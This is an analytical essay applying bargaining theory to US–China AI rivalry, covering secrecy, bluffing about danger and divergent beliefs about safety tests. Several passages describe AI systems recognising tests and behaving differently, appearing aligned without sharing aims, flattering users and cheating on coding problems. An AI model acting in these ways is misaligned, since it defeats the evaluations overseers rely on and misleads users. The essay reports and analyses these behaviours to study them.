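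Speed makes the problem worse, because a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and use it before a rival's analysts understood it. The work is also spread over many sites, and Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying on them is dangerous, because an agent sent to check a rival's progress can also steal the means of catching up, and the rival may assume that theft is the goal.

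Arnold distinguishes two errors that could follow. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American sabotage would then start a conflict over a threat that didn't exist. Or analysts might miss a powerful new architecture, and the United States would do nothing until China had superintelligence. Reducing one error makes the other more likely, because a government that requires stronger evidence before acting raises fewer false alarms but misses more real advances.

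Both errors are about how far a rival has come, not where the danger begins. On the capability scale, A and B might agree that the limit is 60 while B doesn't know whether A's best system is at 50 or 70. Hidden evidence about the threshold makes it harder to agree on a stopping point, while hidden progress makes it harder to tell whether anyone has passed it. Arnold's argument supports the second claim much more than the first.

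Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence involves poor visibility, with or without a policy of deterrence. They are probably right, but this concedes that hidden information is a cause of instability. They make a stronger argument when they claim that security at most laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can get at their information. Brundage gives examples of such leaks. Hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 American prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

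If espionage works that well, the information is less private than the theory requires. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, although Chinese companies partly make up for this by publishing many of their models. The leakage may also not last. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security after its hacking incident. Stronger security would protect dangerous systems from theft, but it would also leave foreign governments knowing less about them.

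### Incentives to misrepresent danger

Secrecy would matter less if governments could believe each other's statements, but in July 1914 they could not. When the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might join a war, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg suspected that Britain and France might think Germany was bluffing and be bluffing in return. He was also concealing how strongly Germany had backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Because he was hiding this, he could not ask Britain directly what it would do, and Fearon suggests that the concealment also delayed the stronger British warning that might have made him reconsider. A government that has had a serious AI accident could be in the same position, since asking a rival whether it has seen anything similar would reveal that something had happened.

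Fearon wrote about threats to fight, so applying his reasoning to AI danger is an inference. It suggests that a state that is behind would overstate the danger to slow the leader, that the leader would play down its accidents to avoid pressure to stop, and that each would discount what the other said. Chinese experts' public warnings against an AI race, such as those in Chen's Global Times article, are what a sceptical American official would expect to hear from a country that wanted to catch up. The experts may well be sincere, but they would say much the same if they were not.

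Arnold also argues that a state trying to avoid sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI systems look less advanced than they are. States are usually tempted to look strong, but this strategy resembles Japan's concealment of its army. Arnold presents it as rational but does not document a case. Rendall and colleagues come closer to evidence by citing Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose research attributes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of them probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and an interest in competitive policies. If so, a government may already have a distorted picture of its rival when it enters negotiations.

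Some invented numbers show how a true warning could fail. Suppose the leading state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival's laboratories have found serious evidence of danger. It would put the risk of losing control of its next system at 50 percent if they have and 5 percent if they have not. Before hearing anything, it therefore estimates the risk at 18.5 percent (0.3 × 50 plus 0.7 × 5). It will tolerate a risk of up to 25 percent, so it stops only if a warning raises its estimate above that. A rival with real evidence always warns, but a rival without any might warn too, and the leader has to guess how often it would.

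| How often a rival without evidence would still warn | Leader's estimate of the risk after a warning | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 18.5% | Continues |
| Half the time | 25.8% | Stops |
| One time in ten | 41.5% | Stops |
| Never | 50% | Stops |

In the top row, the leader learns nothing from a warning and continues, even if the rival has real evidence that would have made the leader stop. Both states then end up worse off than if the rival could have proved its case. But warnings can work even if the rival is not very honest. In this example, the leader stops as long as it thinks a rival without evidence would bluff no more than about 54 percent of the time.

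States may bluff less about AI danger than about their willingness to fight. A state that calls for a halt on both sides would have to stop its own development too, which is a sacrifice if it thinks its own systems are safe. Fearon acknowledges that statements a state can make without giving anything up can influence some kinds of bargaining, and two states that both want to avoid losing control of AI have more in common than two that want the same territory. But a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might gladly give up its own programme to prevent that, so the leader would be right to doubt its warnings. How much private information obstructs an agreement therefore depends partly on how far behind the cautious state is and on what it fears from losing the race.

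### Whether faster progress would reduce the uncertainty

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that if uncertainty makes rivals dangerous to each other, it might help to get through the uncertain period sooner. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), she means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone" before it arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have, what they intend or what would provoke them.

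Kreps builds on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how one state's efforts to protect itself can make others feel less safe. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AI is harder to assess than nuclear weapons were because there are no missiles to count and companies with their own timetables do much of the work. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would give rivals decades to misjudge each other. Faster development that rivals could observe would let them form stable expectations and agree on basic models of risk. Governments could then use AGI to simulate crises and forecast how a rival would interpret a move. Even partial agreement between their forecasts would make misunderstanding less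 likely.

Brundage, in the same volume, sees the speed of competition as the main danger. Companies that want to be first have reason to cut corners on safety, and he thinks they already do. Some used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testing often lasted only days or weeks. Better procedures may explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies should be fixing more faults before release. He points out that OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and that people reported Anthropic's Claude Code was cheating on programming problems. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had policies allowing them to relax safeguards if competitors did. These examples show that competition can weaken companies' safety work. They do not show that governments would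 behave the same way, but governments that rely on those companies' models may acquire the same faults.

The disagreement is partly about how risk changes with speed. Suppose a slow approach to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 2 percent chance of a major crisis each year. The chance of at least one crisis is then about 33 percent. Shortening the approach to five years at the same yearly risk would cut that to about 10 percent, as Kreps would hope. But if haste raised the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total would be about 34 percent, no better than the slow approach. Whether speed reduces the overall risk depends on these numbers, which neither chapter estimates.

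Kreps can keep her estimate of the yearly risk low because she assumes "a moderate level of transparency". In her scenario, governments and competing companies do not see each other's code or training data, but they see enough test results, computing use and model disclosures to follow one another's progress. Her argument depends mostly on this assumption. A slow race would also be fairly calm if rivals can see that much. Without that visibility, a fast race gives them less time to find out what is happening, which is Arnold's objection to relying on observation.

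Recent experience suggests that faster AI development does not become more visible to outsiders. Rendall and colleagues report that by October 2026 many people expected AGI within a decade, sooner than the 15 to 30 years Kreps gave. The uncertain period may therefore be much shorter than she feared, but the strongest models were still appearing inside laboratories before outsiders could examine them. Rendall and colleagues also expect that a race would encourage secrecy. In Kreps and colleagues, the editors treat this as a central question between the two chapters, because Kreps's proposal fails if pressure to go faster also makes governments less willing to be open.

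She recognises part of the problem. A state that discloses its progress could fall behind one that does not, and she thinks China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage. She proposes small steps that each side can check, using computing records, hardware audits and measurements of energy use. She hopes rivals would accept them because they also want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation. Such measures could plausibly show that a large training run was under way, but Brundage doubts that outward signs alone could show what the computing was for or whether anyone had authorised it. A country can also run data centres abroad, which obscures who controls them, and better algorithms can produce a stronger system from the same chips.

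A government could publish honest test results and still mislead its rival about how an AI system would behave in use. Rendall and colleagues call assessments of AI capability imprecise and often wrong, and note that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do.

Delaney thinks greater transparency would probably make war less likely, but he warns that learning more about an opponent's AI development could make a country more frightened. Suppose country B had assumed that country A was years away from superintelligence, and disclosure shows that A is only months away. B's estimate is now more accurate, but B also has a stronger reason to attack A's data centres before it is too late.

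## The case that rational rivals would correct each other's optimism

Governments can learn about each other from what each is prepared to do, even if neither discloses anything. Suppose a government expects to win a war and then finds that its rival is just as ready to fight. The rival may know something the government doesn't, and that information would probably make the government less confident of winning. If both governments reason like this, their optimism should fade before the fighting starts, so mutual optimism could not explain a war between rational states.

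In 2007, the political scientists Fey and Ramsay turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Mutual Optimism and War*. If the theorem also held for beliefs about AI danger, rivals might not need to open their laboratories to each other, because each could learn what it needed by watching whether the other continued development.

### A bet that nobody should take

Fey and Ramsay start with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll one die and see only their own number. They then announce, at the same time, whether they want to bet. If both want to, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee whatever the result. If either declines, nothing happens.

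Alice might assume that Bob's number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, which makes a 4 good enough to bet on. But if Bob thinks the same way, he bets only with a 4 or more, so Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 is no longer good enough. That leaves the 6, but two players who both hold a 6 would pay a fee to tie, so neither should ever bet.

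In the theorem, secret reports about armies and allies replace the dice, and war replaces the bet. Both governments know that war is wasteful, so some settlement would leave them better off in total. War needs the consent of both, because either can choose a settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on who asked for it. On the eve of war, both know that it is coming, and each knows that the other knows. Fey and Ramsay also assume a common prior, which means that the two governments would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Under these conditions, war never happens in equilibrium, that is, when neither side could do better by changing its plan.

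To prove this, suppose there were some circumstances in which governments A and B both chose to fight. In each of them, both governments would expect more from war than from a settlement, so both would also expect more on average across all of them. But their chances of winning always sum to 100 percent, as do their shares of a settlement, so they cannot both gain on average from a war that also inflicts losses on each.

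The model still rules out war through mutual optimism even if leaders ignore unpleasant news or fail to notice that a report they should have received never came. It no longer rules out such a war if a leader dismisses the true situation as impossible, and it may not if the governments start from different priors.

Fey and Ramsay also put the theorem more simply, saying that if two countries with a "hot line" both know they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with an offer the other will accept. Russia had little chance to make such a call in 1904, because Japan attacked its fleet at Port Arthur before declaring war.

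### Agreeing to disagree

The dice argument belongs to a family of results that began with the mathematician Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The paper proved that if two people share a prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

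Aumann illustrates this with a possibly biased coin, where every degree of bias is equally likely. Two people each see one private toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one third. Once they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If each has seen several tosses but does not know how many the other saw, one exchange may not be enough for them to agree, because an estimate of two thirds could come from a single toss or from three heads in four. But if they keep announcing their revised estimates, they will eventually agree.

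They never have to describe the tosses. In principle, two governments could do the same with the danger threshold, announcing only their estimates and keeping their models, test results and accidents secret. That would avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and persuasion.

But the two people have to trust each other's announcements, and governments have reasons to distort theirs. Even knowing the other side's estimate does not guarantee agreement. Aumann constructs a case in which each person knows the other's estimate, yet one stays at a half and the other at a third, because one of them is unsure how much the other knows. He also admits that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. One explanation he offers is that each suspects the other of systematic errors.

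Economists used similar reasoning to show that two rational people should not both expect to gain from trading the same risky asset. Fey and Ramsay apply it to war, where a decision to fight reveals a side's beliefs, as an announcement would. Since people usually risk more by acting than by talking, relying on decisions instead of announcements might seem to solve the problem of trust.

### A rival that will not settle

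Slantchev and Tarar think the theorem assumes away the main difficulty, because in Fey and Ramsay's model a state that wants peace can have it even if its opponent would do better by fighting. Suppose a settlement gives one state 80 percent of the prize and the other 20 percent. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting, so war is worth 25 percent to each. The state with the smaller share would do better by fighting, but in the model it cannot fight because the other state opts for the settlement. Slantchev and Tarar's *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"* (2010) points out that, under this assumption, the United States could have defeated the Iraqi insurgents by declining to fight them.

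A state that wants peace has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival expects from war, but it may knowingly risk offering less. Suppose war would cost each side 10 percent of the prize, and the rival would win with a probability of 70 percent if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. A strong rival will accept no less than 60 percent of the prize, while a weak one will accept 20 percent. If the state thinks the two are equally likely, it can offer 60 percent and be certain of keeping 40. Or it can offer 20 percent, which leaves it with 80 if the rival is weak but leads to a war worth 20 to it if the rival is strong. The low offer is worth 50 percent on average, so a rational state makes it and accepts an even chance of war. It would make the higher offer only if it thought the rival was more than two-thirds likely to be strong.

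Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this example and denied that it shows mutual optimism causing war. Once the rival refuses, the state knows that it faces a strong opponent, so it is no longer optimistic when the fighting starts. It fights only because the model does not allow a second, larger offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that a state can remain optimistic after its rival refuses an offer. If the rival's chance of winning might be 25, 50 or 75 percent, a refusal rules out only 25. The state may still think 50 is much more likely than 75, and make another offer that the strongest opponent would refuse. Allowing unlimited further offers would not produce sensible bargaining either, because a state that was happy with the status quo could keep making hopeless offers forever and its rival could do nothing about it. Real crises have deadlines, and a government that keeps stalling may be attacked.

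They also doubt that readiness to fight reveals much. If a handshake sealed a trade, only someone who expected to profit would offer a hand, and the other person could draw the right conclusion. If a handshake started a war, a weak state might offer its hand too, hoping for concessions before its rival took it. The rival cannot tell confidence from bluff unless bluffing risks war. This seems the most damaging of their objections, because rivals correct their optimism by assuming that a willing opponent must have good reasons to fight.

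Their appendix also shows that Fey and Ramsay's theorem fails, and war becomes possible again, if a state gets slightly better terms when it stands firm and its rival gives way. If the better terms are worth 2 percent of the prize, and war would leave the state worse off than a settlement by 18 percent of the prize, it should stand firm whenever it puts the chance of a fight below 10 percent. But a small reward justifies only a small risk of war, so the theorem may still be roughly right where governments gain little by standing firm.

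### Optimism without war, and war without optimism

In their reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) describe their earlier model as a "thought experiment", not a realistic picture of conflict. They had designed it so that war should occur exactly when both sides were optimistic. War never occurred in the model, so they concluded that mutual optimism was a faulty explanation for war, then tested that explanation in more realistic settings.

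Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, criticise the model with the low offer. They ask how the rival can be optimistic about its odds when it knows its own strength for certain. They add that Slantchev and Tarar count the other state as optimistic exactly when it is confident enough to make the risky low offer, which makes the link between optimism and war true by definition. Beyond that level of confidence, more optimism goes with less war. A state that sees a 60 percent chance of facing a strong rival and one that sees a 10 percent chance both make the low offer, but the first runs a 60 percent risk of war and the second a 10 percent risk.

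Fey and Ramsay then give both sides private information and try several definitions of mutual optimism: both sides are strong, their expected chances of victory sum to more than 100 percent, or no settlement exists that both prefer to war. Optimism is not both necessary and sufficient for war under any of these definitions, and sometimes it is neither. A state that is weak, but not the weakest it could be, has a reason to prove that it isn't the weakest by making a tougher demand, which its rival may refuse. War can therefore break out even when both sides are almost completely pessimistic.

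*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) drops the assumption that war needs two willing sides, so either country can start one. Suppose each country is equally likely to have poison gas that it can use in an attack, gas masks but no usable gas, or neither, and knows only its own equipment. Peace gives each country half the prize, and war costs each at most a little less than 7 percent of the prize. The table shows the first country's chance of winning and what happens in equilibrium.

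| First country has | Second country has gas | Second country has masks | Second country has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 50%, war | 30%, war | 90%, war |
| Masks | 70%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace |
| Neither | 10%, war | 50%, peace | 50%, peace |

A country with masks would win 57 percent of the time on average across its possible opponents, but it still does better not to attack. Its decision matters only if the other country is not attacking, and only countries without gas hold back. Against those countries its chances are even, and a war would do it some harm. Two countries with masks therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic at first, so optimism on both sides is not sufficient for war here. It is not necessary either, because a country with gas attacks one with neither gas nor masks, even though the victim expected to do badly.

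Fey and Ramsay prove that when either country can start a war, mutual optimism is never necessary for one. The possibility that a single country is optimistic is enough to guarantee some risk of war. They compare this to an office shared by two students, either of whom can switch on the light. If the light is on when only one student is inside, the presence of both can't be the explanation.

The two pairs of authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think that a rational state may make a demand that leads to war, and that it would revise its beliefs when its rival refused. They differ mainly over whether to blame the war on mutual optimism. For governments in a crisis, it matters more whether they revise their beliefs in time to avoid war. They may if they discover the rival's resolve while they can still change course without much loss, but not if they discover it only once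 the war has begun.

### The July crisis and secret alliances

Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, notes that when Russia ordered a general mobilisation in July 1914, a step certain to bring a European war, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. This is awkward for Fey and Ramsay's theorem, since by their reasoning each side's enthusiasm should have made the other less optimistic. Fey and Ramsay suggest that Germany's leaders may not have been optimistic at all. Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, expected a conflict with Russia within a year or two and wanted to fight while Germany could still come out of it fairly well. That would make the war a case of the commitment problem.

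One crisis with several plausible explanations cannot settle the question. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub looked for a more general pattern in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), using secret alliances as a measure of private information. A secret ally makes a state stronger than its opponent realises. Two states might look evenly matched to outsiders while each has a secret ally whose help would raise its chance of winning to 70 percent. If neither suspects the other's treaty, their estimates of their own chances add up to 140 percent. Once such treaties are known, a researcher can identify states that had hidden grounds for confidence without guessing what their leaders thought.

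According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent anticipates. Bas and Schub concluded that the resulting optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict and a significant factor in it, which is some evidence that governments do not fully correct each other's optimism. However, a government that already expects a war has more reason to seek secret allies, so some secret alliances may result from approaching conflict.

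The finding also does not explain why the correction failed. A rational government should allow for the chance that a stubborn opponent has hidden allies. Some governments may have overlooked that chance, and *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) traces mutual optimism to players who neglect a correlation of this general kind. Others may have considered it and taken the risk, as Slantchev and Tarar would expect. In either case, the hidden facts concerned military strength, where good news for one side is bad news for the other.

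### When both sides think the danger is far off

Optimism about winning an AI race resembles optimism about winning a war. If American and Chinese leaders each expect to build superintelligence first, each should find the other's confidence discouraging. But the conditions of the 2007 theorem fit a race poorly. A government can't end a race by dropping out, as Alice can end the dice game by declining to bet, because its rival can continue. If training runs are secret, there may also be no moment like the eve of war, when both sides know what is about to happen and can still reconsider.

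Rivals can reinforce each other's optimism about the danger threshold instead of correcting it. Fey and Ramsay's proof relies on the two sides' chances of victory adding up to 100 percent, but their chances of keeping control of AI don't have to. An original example with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose the threshold is either high, so that people could control the next generation of AI systems, or low, so that they could not. Before any tests, both governments think the two are equally likely. Each then runs its own tests, which independently give the right answer 75 percent of the time. A government that gets a reassuring result is 75 percent confident that the threshold is high.

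If one side learns that its rival's result was also reassuring, its confidence that the threshold is high should rise to 90 percent. Both results would be reassuring in 56.25 percent of cases if the threshold were high (0.75 × 0.75) but in only 6.25 percent if it were low (0.25 × 0.25), a ratio of nine to one. If the rival's result was alarming, the two results cancel out and the first side's confidence should fall to 50 percent.

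The same arithmetic applies if the governments are in a contest that one of them must win, and each has a private signal about who will win that is right 75 percent of the time.

| What a government with an encouraging result learns | Confidence that the threshold is high | Confidence that it would win a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rival | 75% | 75% |
| Its rival is also encouraged | 90% | 50% |
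| Its rival is discouraged | 50% | 90% |

Rivals who are both optimistic about victory should therefore correct each other, but rivals who are both optimistic about danger make each other more confident. Suppose each government will build the next generation of systems only if it is at least 80 percent confident of keeping control. Neither would go ahead on its own evidence, but both would after comparing notes. Their reasoning is sound, and nine times out of ten the danger threshold really is high. In the remaining case, both build systems they cannot control, partly because each was reassured by the other's optimism.

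Exchanging results works much better when the governments disagree. If one has a reassuring result and the other an alarming one, they start at 75 and 25 percent and both end at 50. If the bar for building were 70 percent instead of 80, the government with the reassuring result would build on its own evidence, but not after the exchange. Rational rivals with a common prior can correct a disagreement about danger by exchanging results, but not an error they share.

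Shared errors may also be more common than the example implies, because it assumes the two sets of tests are independent. Laboratories with similar systems may test them in similar ways. If there were an even chance that the rival's result repeated the government's own, learning that the rival was reassured should raise the government's confidence to 81 percent instead of 90. If the results were certain to match, its confidence should stay at 75 percent. A system that behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested could reassure both governments, and each might take the other's result as independent confirmation.

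### Racing from fear and pretending to be afraid

So far the governments have seen each other's results. If they have to infer them from behaviour, they can easily go wrong, because a government may race for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an enormous prize or fear of what its rival would do with a lead. Suppose four in five governments with alarming results would race anyway. A government with a reassuring result that sees its rival racing should then raise its confidence from 75 to only 77 percent. If it assumed that nobody would race after an alarming result, its confidence would rise to 90 percent.

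A cautious government could make the same mistake. Its estimate starts at 25 percent after an alarming result of its own. If it treated the rival's race as proof of a reassuring result, it would raise that estimate to 50 percent, although the evidence justifies only about 27. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might press on despite a serious risk. If they did, an observer who concluded that they had found nothing alarming would be badly wrong.

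A state that is behind may also feign alarm to slow the leader down, which makes its warnings less credible but doesn't weaken its reassurances. Suppose half of the rivals with reassuring results would claim to have found danger. A warning should then lower a reassured government's confidence from 75 to 68 percent, rather than to 50. In the same example, a rival that says it has found no danger is believable, because a rival with alarming results would have no reason to hide them. That report still raises the government's confidence to 90 percent.

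If a leading state hides its accidents, its rival should discount its apparent calm as well as its warnings. Whether states more often hide danger or exaggerate it probably depends on who is ahead, so a government unsure of its own position would not know which to expect.

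## The case that rivals read the same evidence differently

Exchanging test results can correct a disagreement if both governments trust the tests equally. But governments may disagree about what a test can reveal. They could then see the same result and estimate the danger differently, even if neither is hiding information or bluffing.

Suppose an AI system passes a test meant to catch it disobeying its operators. Before the test, governments A and B both thought there was an even chance that people could control the system, and both accept that a controllable system would always pass. A thinks an uncontrollable system would pass only 10 percent of the time, so A is now 91 percent confident of control. B thinks an uncontrollable system would probably recognise the test and obey, passing 90 percent of the time, so B's confidence rises only to 53 percent. If A treats further tests as independent,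 two more passes raise its confidence to 99.9 percent. B's confidence stays at 53 percent because B assumes that a system able to recognise the first test would recognise the others too.

B has some grounds for this. As Rendall and colleagues explain, a common way of training AI rewards a system for what it does, but its reasons remain largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that shared its operators' aims would behave well, but so would one that had learned to appear to share them. But A could fairly ask what would ever reassure B if passing a test counts for so little.

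### War without a common prior

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) models this kind of disagreement. Two nations bargain over a dispute that they can also fight out. The war is a random walk in which each battle moves one side a step closer to defeat. The nations disagree about who would win if they fought to the end because they have different ideas of how the world works, and so lack a common prior, not because of private information.

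A modest disagreement about battles can become a large one about the war. Suppose each side loses the war once it has lost five more battles than it has won. If A expects to win 60 percent of the battles, it should put its chance of winning the war at 88 percent. If B expects A to win 40 percent of them, B should put A's chance of winning the war at 12 percent.

Battles also give both sides the same evidence. Smith and Stam found that a new dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. If fighting breaks out again, it tends to be shorter when the earlier war was long and caused heavy losses. That makes sense if the two sides learn more from a long war and so have less to disagree about. But they learn by suffering those losses, and the equivalent for AI would be to find the danger threshold by approaching it.

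Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that the model explains too little. They thought attributing a war to different starting beliefs was much like claiming that nations "fight wars because they like to". They also argued that Smith and Stam had underestimated how much disagreement a common prior allows.

In their example, two countries, A and B, watch a third party's war in which a new weapon appears. There are six equally likely states of the world, and A would beat B only in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A's military experience lets it narrow the possibilities to 2 and 6, so it gives itself an even chance of winning. B's different experience leaves it with 2, 5 and 6, so it gives A one chance in three. Both then learn that the true state is not 6. A becomes certain that it would win, while B puts A's chance at a half. The same news has widened the gap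 between their estimates from 17 percentage points to 50, although both are rational and share a prior. In another version, the two countries agree at first, and learning a single fact makes them disagree.

So if Washington and Beijing reacted differently to the same AI accident, that alone would not show that they had different priors. But the countries in the example still have private information, and talking would remove their disagreement. Once A announced that it was certain of victory, B could rule out state 5, where A would not be certain, and would then agree with A. Fey and Ramsay accept that people with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, so only different priors can sustain a disagreement after full disclosure.

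It is harder to say what a different prior would consist of. Fey and Ramsay point out that if education, culture and experience all count as information, nothing obvious remains to make rational people start with different beliefs. In a reply, *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006), Smith and Stam defended their approach as a useful way to study how rational opponents with divergent beliefs might settle their differences through war. The economist Muhamet Yildiz gives a fuller answer in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004). Rationality requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, not with anyone else's. Living in the same world does not guarantee that people's beliefs will merge either, because general experience comes in endlessly many forms, which makes the mathematical conditions for merging very demanding. Beliefs are more likely to converge on a narrow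 question that repeatedly produces the same kind of evidence.

In 2000, the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner raised a more practical objection to Fearon, that informed experts often disagree about how a war will go, so equal access to the facts does not ensure equal estimates. Fearon could reply that such experts are not fully rational by his definition, but governments have to rely on them for advice. In *Classical Realism in World Politics*, Kirshner (2023) still contrasts his approach with what he calls the "hyper-rationalist" perspective of Fearon's school.

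The case for different priors is probably stronger for AI danger than for war. Generals can study centuries of battles, whereas nobody has yet tried to control a superintelligence. Officials have to rely heavily on analogies to estimate the danger, such as earlier machines that people learned to manage, or more intelligent species that displaced less intelligent ones. The evidence so far does little to show which analogy is better.

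### Waiting for the other side to change its mind

Different priors alone need not prevent a deal, but Yildiz found that they may lead two parties to delay one, because each expects future evidence to persuade the other.

In Yildiz's model, two players divide a sum of money. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they try again in the next round, with the money worth slightly less to both. The proposer has an advantage, so a player's bargaining power depends on how often it will get to propose. Each player expects to propose more often than the other thinks it will. Both see who gets each turn and know what the other believes, so neither has private information. He suggests that the turns could represent the shifting sympathies of a mediator, such as the United States in talks between Israelis and Palestinians.

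Each player starts with beliefs equivalent to having watched n rounds, in which player 1 proposed m1 times according to player 1 but only m2 times according to player 2. After they play t actual rounds, with player 1 proposing in m of them, player 1 estimates its chance of proposing in any later round as (m1 + m)/(n + t), and player 2 estimates that same chance as (m2 + m)/(n + t). The estimates differ by (m1 − m2)/(n + t), which shrinks with every round, regardless of who proposes.

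If the money keeps a fraction d of its value from one round to the next, the players settle once another round would narrow the gap by about (1 − d)/d or less. Before that, each hopes to gain more from the other's change of mind than it loses by waiting. Both can work out the settlement date before they start.

Let n be 10, m1 be 6 and m2 be 4, so the players begin 20 percentage points apart, and let the money lose 0.1 percent of its value each round. Under Yildiz's formulas, they settle at round 33 or 34, when they are still more than four points apart, because their learning has slowed by then. Their disagreement would not become too small to cause any delay until about round 1,988.

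If both players hold their beliefs much more firmly, as if they had watched 200 earlier rounds instead of 10, they settle at once, even though they are still 20 points apart. Neither expects to change the other's mind soon, so waiting would only waste money. More patient players wait longer, and with enough patience the delay has no limit.

Two governments could postpone an AI agreement in the same way. If A expects another year of uneventful tests to calm B, and B expects an accident to frighten A, each would rather negotiate after the other has changed its mind. If Yildiz is right, two stubborn governments might reach a deal sooner than two that regard each other as open to persuasion. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a large enough gap leaves no stopping point, because there the alternative to a deal was a conflict with fixed expected losses, while Yildiz's players only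 go on to another round of bargaining.

In his model, waiting slowly reduces the value of both players' money at the same rate, which leaves out the worst feature of waiting in an AI race. If development continues during negotiations, A gives up nothing by waiting, while B believes that each month brings everyone closer to losing control. A may not be persuaded until the disaster B wants to prevent has already happened.

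### Why more tests may not bring agreement

Yildiz's players converge because both know how to interpret each turn. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study people who are not quite sure how to interpret what they see.

In an older result, two people with different priors watch the same long series of signals. If they know how informative the signals are, and neither has ruled out the truth, they will both eventually find it and therefore agree. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tiny doubt about how informative the signals are can prevent this agreement.

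Their simplest case is easy to apply to AI tests, using invented numbers. As before, the danger threshold is either high or low. A starts out 67 percent confident that it is high, and B 33 percent. A is 99 percent sure that the tests give the right answer between 79 and 81 percent of the time. B is 99 percent sure that they do so between 69 and 71 percent of the time. Each allows a 1 percent chance that the tests carry no information about the threshold, in which case any share of the results could be reassuring.

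| Tests both governments have seen | Reassuring results | A's confidence that the threshold is high | B's confidence that the threshold is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 8 | Over 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 800 | Over 99% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% | Over 99% |

After ten tests, eight of them reassuring, the governments nearly agree, because B expected about seven reassuring results if the threshold was high. But 800 reassuring results in 1,000 tests are too many for B to attribute to luck. B was almost sure that the figure would be close to 700 or 300, so it concludes that the tests don't measure what it thought they did, discards them and returns to its original 33 percent. If 700 results are reassuring instead, A discards the tests for the same reason and returns to 67 percent.

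Each government could foresee this. A expects the share of reassuring results to settle near 80 or 20 percent, where A would learn the truth and B would learn nothing. B expects the share to settle where B would learn the truth and A would learn nothing. Each is nearly certain that it will learn where the threshold lies and that the two will disagree. Shrinking the 1 percent doubt does not prevent the disagreement if the tests continue for long enough. Bringing the two estimates of accuracy closer together does not prevent it either, as long as the two narrow ranges do not overlap.

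After 800 reassuring results in 1,000 tests, both governments would also give the next test an 80 percent chance of being reassuring. They could agree about everything a laboratory could measure and still disagree about whether people could control the system.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people may rationally come to distrust their evidence, using the example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Residue at one site is strong evidence, and residue at three looks like proof. But if inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they should suspect their instruments or something unusual in the local geology. A spotless safety record could raise similar doubts about an AI system. If the system never misbehaved in thousands of attempts to provoke it, A might become certain that it was safe, while B became certain that it could detect when it was being watched.

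A similar split could develop outside the laboratory. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AI with human aims could make governments complacent. They compare this with nuclear deterrence, which states treat as permanently reliable because it has not failed yet. A government that counts every year without a disaster as evidence of safety will grow more confident. If its rival thinks the real test will come only with much more capable systems, those years will not reassure the rival, and the two governments' views of the danger will diverge.

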